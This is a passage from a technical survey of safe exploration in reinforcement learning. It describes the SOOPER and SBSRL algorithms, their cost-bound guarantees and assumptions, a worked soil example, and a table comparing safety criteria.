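A stricter aim is to meet the bound in every episode, including the first. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) does this with a cautious policy prepared from a simulator or recorded data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent follow a more ambitious policy as long as the cautious one can still take over.

Before each action, the agent checks whether

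> cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a) < c,

where Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the expected cost of taking action a now and following the cautious policy afterwards. If the sum reaches c, the cautious policy takes over. Suppose the bound is 5, the agent has already incurred a cost of 3, and discounting is negligible. It may take an action with a Q of 1.5 but not one with a Q of 2.5. Unlike CBEETLE, which deducts expected costs from its budget, SOOPER counts the costs that have actually occurred.

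The estimate is pessimistic because it adds a cost wherever the learned model is uncertain. As the model improves, this added cost shrinks and the cautious policy intervenes less often. Between episodes, the agent trains in the learned model, where a simulated run ends as soon as the check fails. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would still collect, so it learns to avoid interventions when it can safely earn more reward without them. The agent explores because it receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states.

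Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the bound in every episode. They also bound the total loss of reward over all episodes, whereas earlier guarantees often covered only the final policy. The proof assumes normally distributed noise, known limits on how sharply the dynamics, rewards and costs can change, and error bars that contain the true dynamics. It also assumes a cautious policy that meets the cost bound in every environment considered plausible at the outset.

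The probability 1 − δ is taken over uncertainty about the environment, while the expected cost averages over chance outcomes within each environment. The policy in the soil example would fail this criterion if loose soil were among the plausible environments, because its expected cost there is 40. However, a policy that costs 40 on a tenth of its runs in every environment would still pass with a bound of 5. The criterion is therefore stricter than a Bayesian average about uncertainty over environments, but no stricter about rare, costly runs within an environment.

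In the experiments, SOOPER used an ensemble of neural networks instead of the statistical model from the proof, and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. On five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to prepare the cautious policy, SOOPER kept its average cost within the bound throughout training. It earned at least as much reward as every competing method that also stayed within the bound.

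Wendl and colleagues also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around three tyres to a goal. Over five repetitions, the car earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy, and its average cost stayed within the bound during training. They describe learning from a single run without resets as an open problem. The rover and the agent in the 2017 paper both have to learn this way.

### Checking a sample of environments

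Vignola and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SOOPER, argue that SOOPER's pessimistic additions can be too cautious and that its exploration bonus needs careful tuning. Their algorithm, SBSRL, samples a finite number of possible environments and requires the policy to meet a slightly tightened cost bound in each.

In the soil example, if loose soil has a probability of 0.1, the chance that 29 independent draws all miss it is below 5%. If the sample includes loose soil, the planner rejects the policy that has a cost of 40 there. With continuous dynamics, no draw matches the true environment exactly, so the sample needs at least one draw that is close enough, and the tightening covers the remaining difference.

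The number of draws that guarantees this can be enormous. Vignola and colleagues use the condition

> M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d (B²/2 + φ))),

where d is the dimension of the state, B limits how far the true dynamics can differ from the designer's initial model, and φ grows as the required closeness increases. For d = 4, B = 2, φ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 488,000 draws. For B = 1 it gives about 1,200. They describe the condition as a worst case and report that far fewer draws are enough in practice, so a practical run relies on experience where the proof relies on M.

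SBSRL also treats exploration as a constraint. The policy must visit states uncertain enough to provide a minimum amount of information, but otherwise maximises reward. If the most rewarding policy already provides this information, the agent follows it.

The theory requires a policy that meets the bound with room to spare in every environment allowed at the start. Under this requirement and additional smoothness assumptions, Vignola and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the bound in every episode with high probability, and that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy after finitely many episodes. They report safe learning in simulation and on a real robot, including with neural ensembles.

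The following table compares the criteria. "Chance" means the variation between runs in the same environment.

| Method | What is random | What the method limits or maximises | When this applies | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost planning, as in CBRL-ALP | Environment and chance | Limits average total cost | Over the whole prior, from the start | Prior, rewards and costs |
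| Percentile criterion | Environment; chance enters as an average | Maximises the expected return reached in a chosen share of environments | Over the whole prior | Prior |
| δ-safe exploration | Environment and chance | Limits the probability of losing the way back | At a random recall time, separately for each plan | Prior and a home state |
| RA-BAMCP | Environment and chance | Maximises average return over the worst α share of runs | Over a run of fixed length | A prior with easily computed posteriors |
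| Wang and Zhou's nested CVaR | Environment, anew at each planned step; chance enters as an average | Maximises a pessimistic value | Under the current posterior, with less pessimism as data accumulate | Prior |
| Safe PSRL | Environment and chance | Limits the sum of cost violations, with cancellation between episodes | Over all episodes together | Prior and an achievable cost c₀ below the bound |
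| SOOPER | Chance; the environment is fixed but unknown | Limits expected cost | In every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ | A safe fallback policy, smoothness limits and reliable error bars |
| SBSRL | Chance; the environment is fixed but unknown | Limits expected cost | In every episode, with high probability | An initial model, a limit on its error, and a policy class with spare room under the bound |
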